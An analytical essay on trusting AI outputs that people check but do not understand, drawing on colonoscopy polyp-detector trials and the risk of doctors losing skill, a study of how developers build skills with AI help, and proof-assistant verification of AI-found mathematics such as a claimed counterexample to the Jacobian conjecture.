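*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial of 795 patients in which the rate was 59.1% with the GI Genius detector and 46.6% without it. The gain was statistically significant for doctors who had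 done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, but not for the others.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found the reverse with the same product in Norway. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. With the detector on, that share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% among seven less experienced doctors. Among six experienced ones it fell from 28.3% to 26.7%, which could easily be chance. Past trials measured the combined performance of particular doctors and a machine, so a hospital can't infer from their average how much the detector would help its own staff.

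The example also shows that people must be able to decode a machine's verdict, but only its verdict, before its track record can justify acting on a new output. The doctor knows that a mark on the screen means "look here", and she takes a second look to decide whether to remove anything. If the machine displayed only a list of internal states, nobody could say whether it had been right, so it couldn't have a track record.

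Past cases also have to resemble the new one in whatever affects accuracy, including the patients, the equipment and what people do with the result. The face classifier and the pneumonia network failed because their new cases differed from the past ones.

Finally, somebody has to count the errors, which requires a way of finding out the truth that doesn't depend on the machine. A pathologist can identify false alarms by examining the tissue a doctor removes. But if neither the doctor nor the detector notices a growth, the clinic has no record of it, perhaps until it becomes cancer years later. The detection rate measures what doctors find and is only indirect evidence of what they miss. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* notes that large studies have yet to establish whether better detection leads to fewer cancers and deaths.

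### When a good average hides a bad group

Even an honest count of errors can mislead if the errors are concentrated in one kind of case. Suppose that a model gets 95% of 1,000 cases right, as follows:

| Cases | Number | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 99% | 9 |
| Difficult | 100 | 59% | 41 |
| All | 1,000 | 95% | 50 |

If a doctor who is right 80% of the time on both kinds of case follows the model on the ordinary ones and overrules it on the difficult ones, she gets 971 cases right (891 + 80), compared with 950 if she always follows it. But if she knows only that the model is weak on some cases, not which ones, and overrules it on 100 cases at random, she gets about 935 right, which is worse than always following it.

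One remedy is to measure accuracy separately for different groups, such as older patients or images from a particular camera. This requires only the model's answers, the true answers and a group label for each case, so nobody has to decode the model. But someone must suspect beforehand which groups the model handles badly, and small groups give rough estimates. With 100 difficult cases, the figure of 59% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and with ten cases it would be nearly useless.

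Another remedy is to have the model output its confidence in each answer. This confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the model is right, so that about 70% of the answers with 70% confidence are correct. A model with 95% confidence in every case in the table would be perfectly calibrated, but that wouldn't help the doctor decide which answers to overrule. She needs the confidence to be higher for ordinary cases than for difficult ones, such as 99% and 59%. She can then overrule the model whenever its confidence falls below 80%, her own accuracy, without knowing what makes a case difficult. This works only as long as the confidence stays accurate for new patients, which someone has to keep checking.

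Neither remedy reveals why the model fails. Suppose the difficult cases are photographs of moles where a surgeon has drawn on the skin. Once someone works out that the model responds to the ink, doctors can take the picture before they draw, and engineers can add inked but harmless moles to the training set. A clinic that has never tested the model can also predict trouble if its surgeons use ink. The clinic couldn't learn this from subgroup tests at other hospitals unless someone had recorded which photographs had ink in them.

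Finding the cause therefore takes some decoding, in the sense that a person must understand what the model is responding to. This doesn't always require looking at internal states. Someone might look through the 41 wrong answers, notice the ink, and confirm the suspicion by showing the model the same moles with and without the ink. Internal methods should matter more when people can't see the cause in the pictures or wouldn't think to look for it.

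### Readable models or better testing

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models for high-stakes decisions and build readable ones instead. She reasons that an explanation added afterwards can't be completely faithful to an opaque model, because if it were, it could replace the model. She also disputes that readable models are generally less accurate, at least for data such as age and criminal history, where each input means something by itself. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS did.

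Rudin also points to typing errors in the data people enter into COMPAS, which seems like her best argument against relying on a track record. A tool can be right about most defendants and still be wrong about one because a clerk entered the wrong number, and nobody may notice if the calculation is secret or too complicated to follow. If the tool uses a few readable rules, the defendant's lawyer can check each input. A doctor using a readable model can likewise see that it doesn't account for something like a patient's recent transplant, which is a reason to overrule it in that case.

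People also have to test a readable model, because reading its rules for predicting arrests doesn't tell them how often those rules are wrong about women over fifty. The case for readable models is weaker for images and video, where a single pixel means almost nothing. Rudin has proposed networks that compare parts of an image with stored examples. But where no readable model is as accurate, a hospital has to decide how many more missed diagnoses it would accept to have a model that people can read.

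Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that thorough validation protects patients better than current explanations of opaque models do. A heatmap may show that a network relied on one area of a chest X-ray, but not whether it used a sign of pneumonia there or something irrelevant. A doctor is likely to assume that the network used what she would have used, and may therefore trust it more. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend testing models on the hospital's own patients and on patients elsewhere. They and Rudin agree that explanations added afterwards are unreliable, and disagree mainly about what should replace them.

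*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximate explanation can give doctors a working understanding of a model, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. The accuracy claim fits poorly with Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, in which explanations made no significant difference on average. The point about justification is more persuasive, because a doctor may owe a patient reasons even if giving them doesn't improve the treatment. European law already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions.

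Other ethicists object that accuracy helps patients only if doctors respond well to the model, so a slightly less accurate model that doctors understand might help more. That could be true, but researchers should test it by giving one group of doctors the readable model and another the opaque one, then comparing how their patients fare. The conflicting results from Denmark and Norway are a reminder that the doctors using a model can matter as much as the model itself.

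### What reliance may cost in skill

People who rely on a machine may get worse at the work they would need to do to notice its errors. Budzyń and colleagues looked for this effect at four Polish centres that introduced a polyp detector at the end of 2021 and then had it on or off depending on the date of the examination. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction and the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms.

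Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the detector become less motivated and less focused without it. But the rate with the detector on was 25.3%, also lower than the 28.4% from before anyone had it. Lost skill could explain this if the detector made up for only part of the loss, or something else could have lowered the rate both with and without the detector. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, largely because Poland suspended its national screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed in ways the adjustment didn't capture. The doctors may also have spent less time on each patient, but the researchers had no data on how long they looked.

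The exposure was also short. The 734 later examinations with AI, about 39 per doctor, are not many to undo an average of 27.6 years of experience. Budzyń and colleagues say that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change over a few months for reasons other than AI exposure. A change in attention would be more plausible than a loss of skill, and probably easier to reverse.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this one study. Pedersen and colleagues tested for deskilling more directly by having 13 doctors perform 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the detector, then with it, and then without it again. The experienced doctors found a growth in 28.3% of examinations at the start and 27.2% after the detector was removed. Chance could easily explain that difference, although the data are also compatible with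 a fall of about 5 points. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this may not reflect learning. The three with the lowest rates at the start did few examinations in the last phase, and the gain nearly vanished once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination.

The Norwegian doctors knew in the last phase that the detector was gone, whereas in Poland its availability depended on the date. If the problem is attention, this might explain why only the Polish rate fell. Some other reports are more encouraging. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, conclude from a study of six doctors that training with a detector improves later colonoscopies, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls another set of results reassuring. So far, the evidence doesn't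 show that detectors generally make experienced doctors worse.

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to work on two tasks using Trio, a Python library that was new to them. About half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that used GPT-4o and could write complete solutions to both tasks. All the developers then took a quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the library's main ideas.

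In Shen and Tamkin's study, developers who had an AI coding assistant scored 17% lower than those who didn't (p = 0.010). The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* reports averages of around 50% and 65%. The developers with the assistant also didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to it. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because its members ran into errors and had to fix them on their own.

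How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. Average scores ranged from 65% to 86% in the three patterns where people kept thinking for themselves, such as by asking for explanations, and from 24% to 39% in the other three. Those who handed over the whole task finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. But each pattern included only a few people, and they chose their own way of working. Developers who ask why code works may already be better at learning. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so we don't know whether the gap would last.

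Even so, the result matters for relying on a track record, because the quiz tested the skills people need to find errors in a machine's code. If a team's newer members never acquire those skills, the team may record fewer errors just because fewer people can recognise them, and the machine will look more reliable than it is. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the systems now tracking AI adoption are much better at observing how people use skills they already have than at observing whether new people are acquiring skills. A hospital could watch for this by switching its detector off on randomly chosen days, as the Polish centres did, and tracking each doctor's results on those days for several years.

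## Using results that have been checked but not understood

A good track record only makes a machine's next answer likely to be right. If the machine supplies a certificate, such as the factors 83 and 97 for the claim that 8051 is not prime, people can check the answer itself, however often the machine has been wrong before.

Finding a certificate can take much more work than checking it. Someone who divides 8051 by each prime in turn, starting with 2, finds a factor on the twenty-third try, but checking the answer takes one multiplication. A shortcut is to notice that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. The same method gives 4891 = 70² − 3² = 67 × 73. Someone who has only the factors of 8051 can be certain that it isn't prime but can't use them to factor 4891, while someone who knows the shortcut can factor both numbers.

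Not every claim has such a short certificate. For example, 8053 is prime, but a pair of numbers can't show this, because a prime has no factors except 1 and itself. Showing it takes an argument that rules out every other possible factor. Most theorems are about infinitely many cases, so their certificates have to be proofs.

### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written as computer code. Asterisk's *Automating Math* compares using one to clicking a "verify" button. Lean, a popular proof assistant, tests whether each step follows from the definitions, a few basic axioms and theorems it has already checked. An argument with a gap fails, whoever wrote it. According to *Accelerating mathematics*, a post about Lean, a false proof from a language model can therefore no longer pass as a true one, although a proof that passes may still be amateurish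 or needlessly convoluted.

Lean can't tell whether the statement it has checked is the one people had in mind. Suppose someone wants to know for which real numbers x

√(3 − x) − √(x + 1) > ½

On paper, −2 isn't a solution, because √(−1) isn't a real number. But Lean's library defines the square root of every negative number as 0, so in Lean the left side at x = −2 is √5 − 0, or about 2.24. Unless the person adds the condition that x is at least −1, Lean will accept a proof that −2 is a solution.

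People make mistakes in formal statements. Macbeth (2025) shows a 1962 olympiad problem that a standard benchmark stated incorrectly. In *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, a talk at Stanford, the mathematician Terence Tao describes AI programs reporting that they couldn't prove a lemma because it had a counterexample, and people then discovering that they had formalized the lemma incorrectly. Lean's main library also lacks hundreds of definitions that modern mathematicians use. Somebody has to write these, and a mistake in one changes the meaning of every theorem that uses it.

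Once people have confirmed the theorem's statement and definitions, they can use it without reading the proof. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes how mathematicians can break a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and put them back together. Mathematicians usually work in groups of two or three, partly because one careless collaborator can ruin a whole proof. Lean checks that each piece is correct, so a stranger or an unreliable machine can safely contribute one.

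Someone who accepts a million-line proof because Lean accepted it is still relying on Lean's track record. But Lean checks every proof the same way, using one small program that many people have examined, so it is much easier to trust than a new AI model.

Understanding can also come long before a formal check. Specialists had understood the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for about thirty years before its formalization in Lean, which Baker (2026) mentions as recent news in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*. AI has made it common for results to be formally checked before people understand them.

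### A counterexample short enough for a social media post

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a 216-character counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dated from 1939. He had used the model Claude Fable 5, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn several numbers into several others using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near a point. Near a point where the determinant isn't zero, different inputs have different outputs. According to the conjecture, if the determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse, so no two inputs have the same output, however far apart they are.

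Alpöge's map turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Three different inputs all give (−1/4, 0, 0), as anyone can confirm by hand:

| Input (x, y, z) | First output | Second output | Third output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
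| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | 3/2 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

Confirming that the determinant is −2 everywhere takes longer. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, calls this a "tedious but simple" exercise. On 20 July, Baez (2026) explained how to do both checks by computer and added that several people already had.

In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) then checked the map with Isabelle, another proof assistant. Isabelle confirmed the determinant and the three inputs. It also confirmed that the map has no polynomial inverse and that similar counterexamples exist in every dimension above three. Ramos and colleagues used AI to help write the formal proofs, but this is no reason to doubt the proofs, because Isabelle checked every step. They make no claim about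 the two-dimensional case, which is still open. None of these checks shows how Fable found the map or why it works.

### OpenAI's formal proofs

A person can check Alpöge's map in an afternoon, but most new theorems need much longer proofs. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, in which Astra, a model not yet released, solved ten problems that had been open for at least a decade. Quartz (2026) reports that the release included a 249-page manuscript and a Lean proof of every result, none of which used "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step.

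Lean checked the steps. OpenAI says that the model produced the arguments, that OpenAI staff helped formalize the proofs, and that the company takes responsibility for their correctness. Since the code is public, outsiders can compare the formal statements with the original problems. They should also look for extra axioms, because a proof can avoid "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, by assuming what it needs.

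OpenAI put the cost of each solution at under $2,000, but Willison (2026) points out that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. That number matters to someone who wants to rely on the model's next unchecked proof, but it doesn't affect whether people can rely on the ten proofs that Lean has accepted.

In October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts from another unreleased model under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many, but not all, came with Lean proofs, and The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Readers of those results must find a specialist to check them or rely on the model's track record. OpenAI had said of an earlier set of AI-written proofs, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review".

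Even when a result has been formalized, someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript, and then work out what is interesting about the result. At a week per manuscript, one mathematician would need nearly fourteen years for the whole set.

### What a check allows

Whether a check is enough depends on what someone wants to do with the result. For Alpöge's map, the answers are roughly as follows:

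| Action | Is the check enough? |
|---|---|
| Citing it | Yes. Anyone can state that the conjecture is false in three dimensions. |
| Applying it | Yes. To get a counterexample in four dimensions, add a fourth number that the map leaves unchanged. |
| Ruling things out | Yes. Every claimed proof of the conjecture in three dimensions must contain an error, and any result that assumed the conjecture needs another argument. |
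| Generalizing it | Mostly not. The formula gives little indication of which changes to it would also work. |
| Teaching it | In part. A lecturer can go through the check, but can't explain how anyone would think of the map. |
| Choosing the next problem | In part. Two dimensions is the obvious next case, but the check doesn't help anyone decide whether to look for a proof or for another counterexample. |

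The step to four dimensions, which Cook calls trivial, is also a kind of generalization. So people can extend a result a little without understanding it, but not much. Choosing problems may matter most in the long run. The mathematician Emily Riehl argues in Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete* that working out which theorems are worth proving is what drives the field forward.

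### What an explanation adds

Tao explained the map in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), posted on his blog What's new within two days of the announcement. He says that the bare formula looks like a "massive miracle". For a map of this degree, the determinant could contain 1,329 terms besides the constant, and all of them have to cancel, although there are only 360 coefficients to adjust. Nobody would expect to find such a map by trying formulas at random. (The post gives 1,299 terms and 120 coefficients instead of 1,329 and 360. The 1,299 is an arithmetic slip, and the 120 counts only the coefficients in one of the three polynomials.)

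Tao's explanation starts from the multiplication of polynomials. Consider

(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3)

The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) is the product of a linear polynomial and a quadratic one in three ways, since the linear factor can be t − 1, t − 2 or t − 3. A map that takes a linear and a quadratic polynomial to their product will therefore usually have three inputs for each output. But suppose the input is t − 1 and (t − 2)(t − 3), and the linear factor's root moves from 1 to 1.01. The root near 1 in the product must still belong to the linear factor, so nearby inputs have different outputs. The conjecture rules out this combination, in which nearby inputs have different outputs but inputs further apart can share one.

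The hard part is getting the dimensions right. A linear polynomial has two coefficients and a quadratic one has three, so each input consists of five numbers. Tao imposes one equation that ensures the factors have no root in common and rules out multiplying one factor by a constant and dividing the other by it. Another equation restricts the products to a three-dimensional slice. Both sides now have three dimensions, but the inputs form a curved shape inside five-dimensional space, while the conjecture is about ordinary triples of numbers. For one of the three possible kinds of slice, polynomials can relabel the curved shape as ordinary triples, and the result is essentially Alpöge's map. Tao says he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for why this works.

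Someone who has only the formula can use it to refute the conjecture without knowing that the three inputs in the table come from the three choices of linear factor, or which other slices are not worth trying. A reader learns both by following the argument.

### Proofs that nobody can give a talk on

In his Stanford talk, Tao divides work on a proof into generation, verification and digestion. Digestion means finding the main ideas, seeing how they connect to earlier work and working out which new questions they raise. Mathematicians used to do most of this while finding the proof, since they had to spend months on it. AI has made generation and verification much faster, but Tao says digestion "has not budged". He thinks the right test of a solution is whether someone can give a talk about it and answer the audience's questions.

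He finds many failures of this test on a website that collects about a thousand problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. People post AI-generated proofs there, adding that they have no time to check or explain them, and at the time of the talk about 20 were waiting for someone else to do so. Even the correct proofs can be hard to learn from. In a ten-page proof that Liam Price obtained from a GPT model, one of the key lemmas is Mertens's theorem, a standard result about prime numbers, but the lemma isn't labeled as such, so a reader could easily mistake it for one of the new ideas.

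Even the person who posed a problem may have to work to understand its solution. *Even more on AI and math* reports that a colleague from a neighbouring field got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to solve one of the blogger's open problems on the first try. The proof runs to more than seven pages of mathematics, which the blogger calls unfortunate, and the blogger had to start trying to understand it like everybody else.

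A machine-checked proof may delay one that people can understand. Tao imagines an AI that formalizes the enormous classification of finite simple groups in a million lines of unreadable code. Mathematicians would be certain the theorem is true, but anyone who then wrote a clear, reusable version would get little credit, because the profession rewards whoever is first. Bessis jokes in *The fall of the theorem economy* that "expository work counts negative" among mathematicians.

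Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, a guest post on Tao's blog, proposes that universities give academic credit for "motivated explanations", much as mathematicians have always got credit for proving open problems. Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «If math is more than proof»*, writes that a proof explains why a theorem is true, while a motivated explanation also covers why the question is worth asking and how someone might have thought of the answer. Sanderson accepts that this is a vaguer goal than finding proofs. That is a difficulty because Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but no program can certify that an explanation is good.

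### Whether checked results are "rootless"

Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, a preprint dated November, build a general theory on these complaints. They quote Sanderson's remark that "every AI-generated proof is born an unsolved exposition problem". They also summarise a thread in which Tao says that AI-generated solutions often lead to fewer seminars and collaborations than a solution normally would, and that some of the people who post them can't answer questions about them. Chuma and colleagues trace all this to Polanyi's view that explicit knowledge always rests on tacit knowledge. They call a result *rootless* if it meets three conditions:

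- It is explicit, so that others can check it.
- There is no record of how anyone reached it that a person could follow step by step.
- Nobody yet has the feel for why it works that they would need in order to extend it, teach it or judge what it is for.

By this definition, Alpöge's map was rootless when he announced it. They also consider a new Lean proof rootless, because a computer can follow it line by line but a person usually can't learn from it by doing the same.

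The term describes something real, but it explains less than it seems to. Chuma and colleagues want the term to explain why such results are hard to extend and teach, but its last condition already requires that nobody can do either. We still need to find out how many checked results stay in this state and for how long, and the preprint gives no figures on either.

The missing ingredient probably does not have to be tacit, either. Tao wrote down much of it for Alpöge's map in a post that any mathematician can read. Chuma and colleagues could reply that readers need tacit skill to follow the post. That is surely true, but readers need tacit skill to follow any proof.

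The preprint goes too far when it calls a rootless result "true but idle", something that people can cite but can't use as they use other knowledge. Anyone who was trying to prove the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions had a very good reason to stop in July, whether or not they understood the map. Nor did the follow-up work dry up. Chuma and colleagues themselves cite a report that tens of sequel papers appeared within a week, many of them written with the help of AI. (Papers are easier to produce than seminars, though, so Tao's complaint could still be right.)

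Their best argument is that proof assistants remove a reason to read proofs closely. When people had to check a proof themselves, they came to understand it along the way. A certified proof could therefore attract fewer careful readers than a doubtful one. This seems plausible for the hundreds of results in OpenAI's October release. It didn't happen with the Jacobian counterexample, but few results will be as famous.

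Chuma and colleagues propose to solve the problem with a computer memory they designed, which would keep an exact record of the steps that led to a result. Two of the four work for a company that sells hardware based on this memory. They describe this use of the memory as "a proposal, not a demonstration", and the mathematical cases don't show that it would help.

### Explanations that came later

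People can come to understand a result after it has been checked. In April 2026, Price submitted the model's proof of Erdős Problem 1196. Nat Sothanaphan and Jared Lichtman then worked out its approach and rewrote it for human readers. In May, according to Chuma and colleagues, a group of eight that included Price, Lichtman and Tao published a paper that developed the main idea, clarified neighbouring problems and gave a cleaner proof of a related conjecture.

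Machines can also help people understand the mathematics. Tao discussed the Jacobian map with an AI chatbot while writing his explanation, and used the chatbot to confirm some of the calculations. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, by Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which writes rough outlines of proofs before completing them. Mathematicians reportedly found these outlines useful for understanding the problems, even when the outlines didn't lead to a proof. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports Tao's suggestion that people could keep libraries of rough machine-made proofs and gradually refine them.

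Human mathematicians have also proved results that others couldn't understand. In the 1970s, William Thurston proved so much about foliations, a topic in geometry, and explained so little of the background that others began to leave the field within a couple of years. People have often come to understand such results later.

It is unclear whether explanations can keep up with checked results. Several excellent mathematicians were willing to work on Problem 1196 and the Jacobian map right away, and both proofs were short. Tao accepts that better prompting would fix some faults in AI-written proofs, such as missing citations, so models may eventually write good explanations themselves. Readers would then need to check the quality of those explanations, which takes longer than running Lean. They could use Tao's test by asking someone who has read only the machine's explanation to give a talk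 on the proof and take questions.
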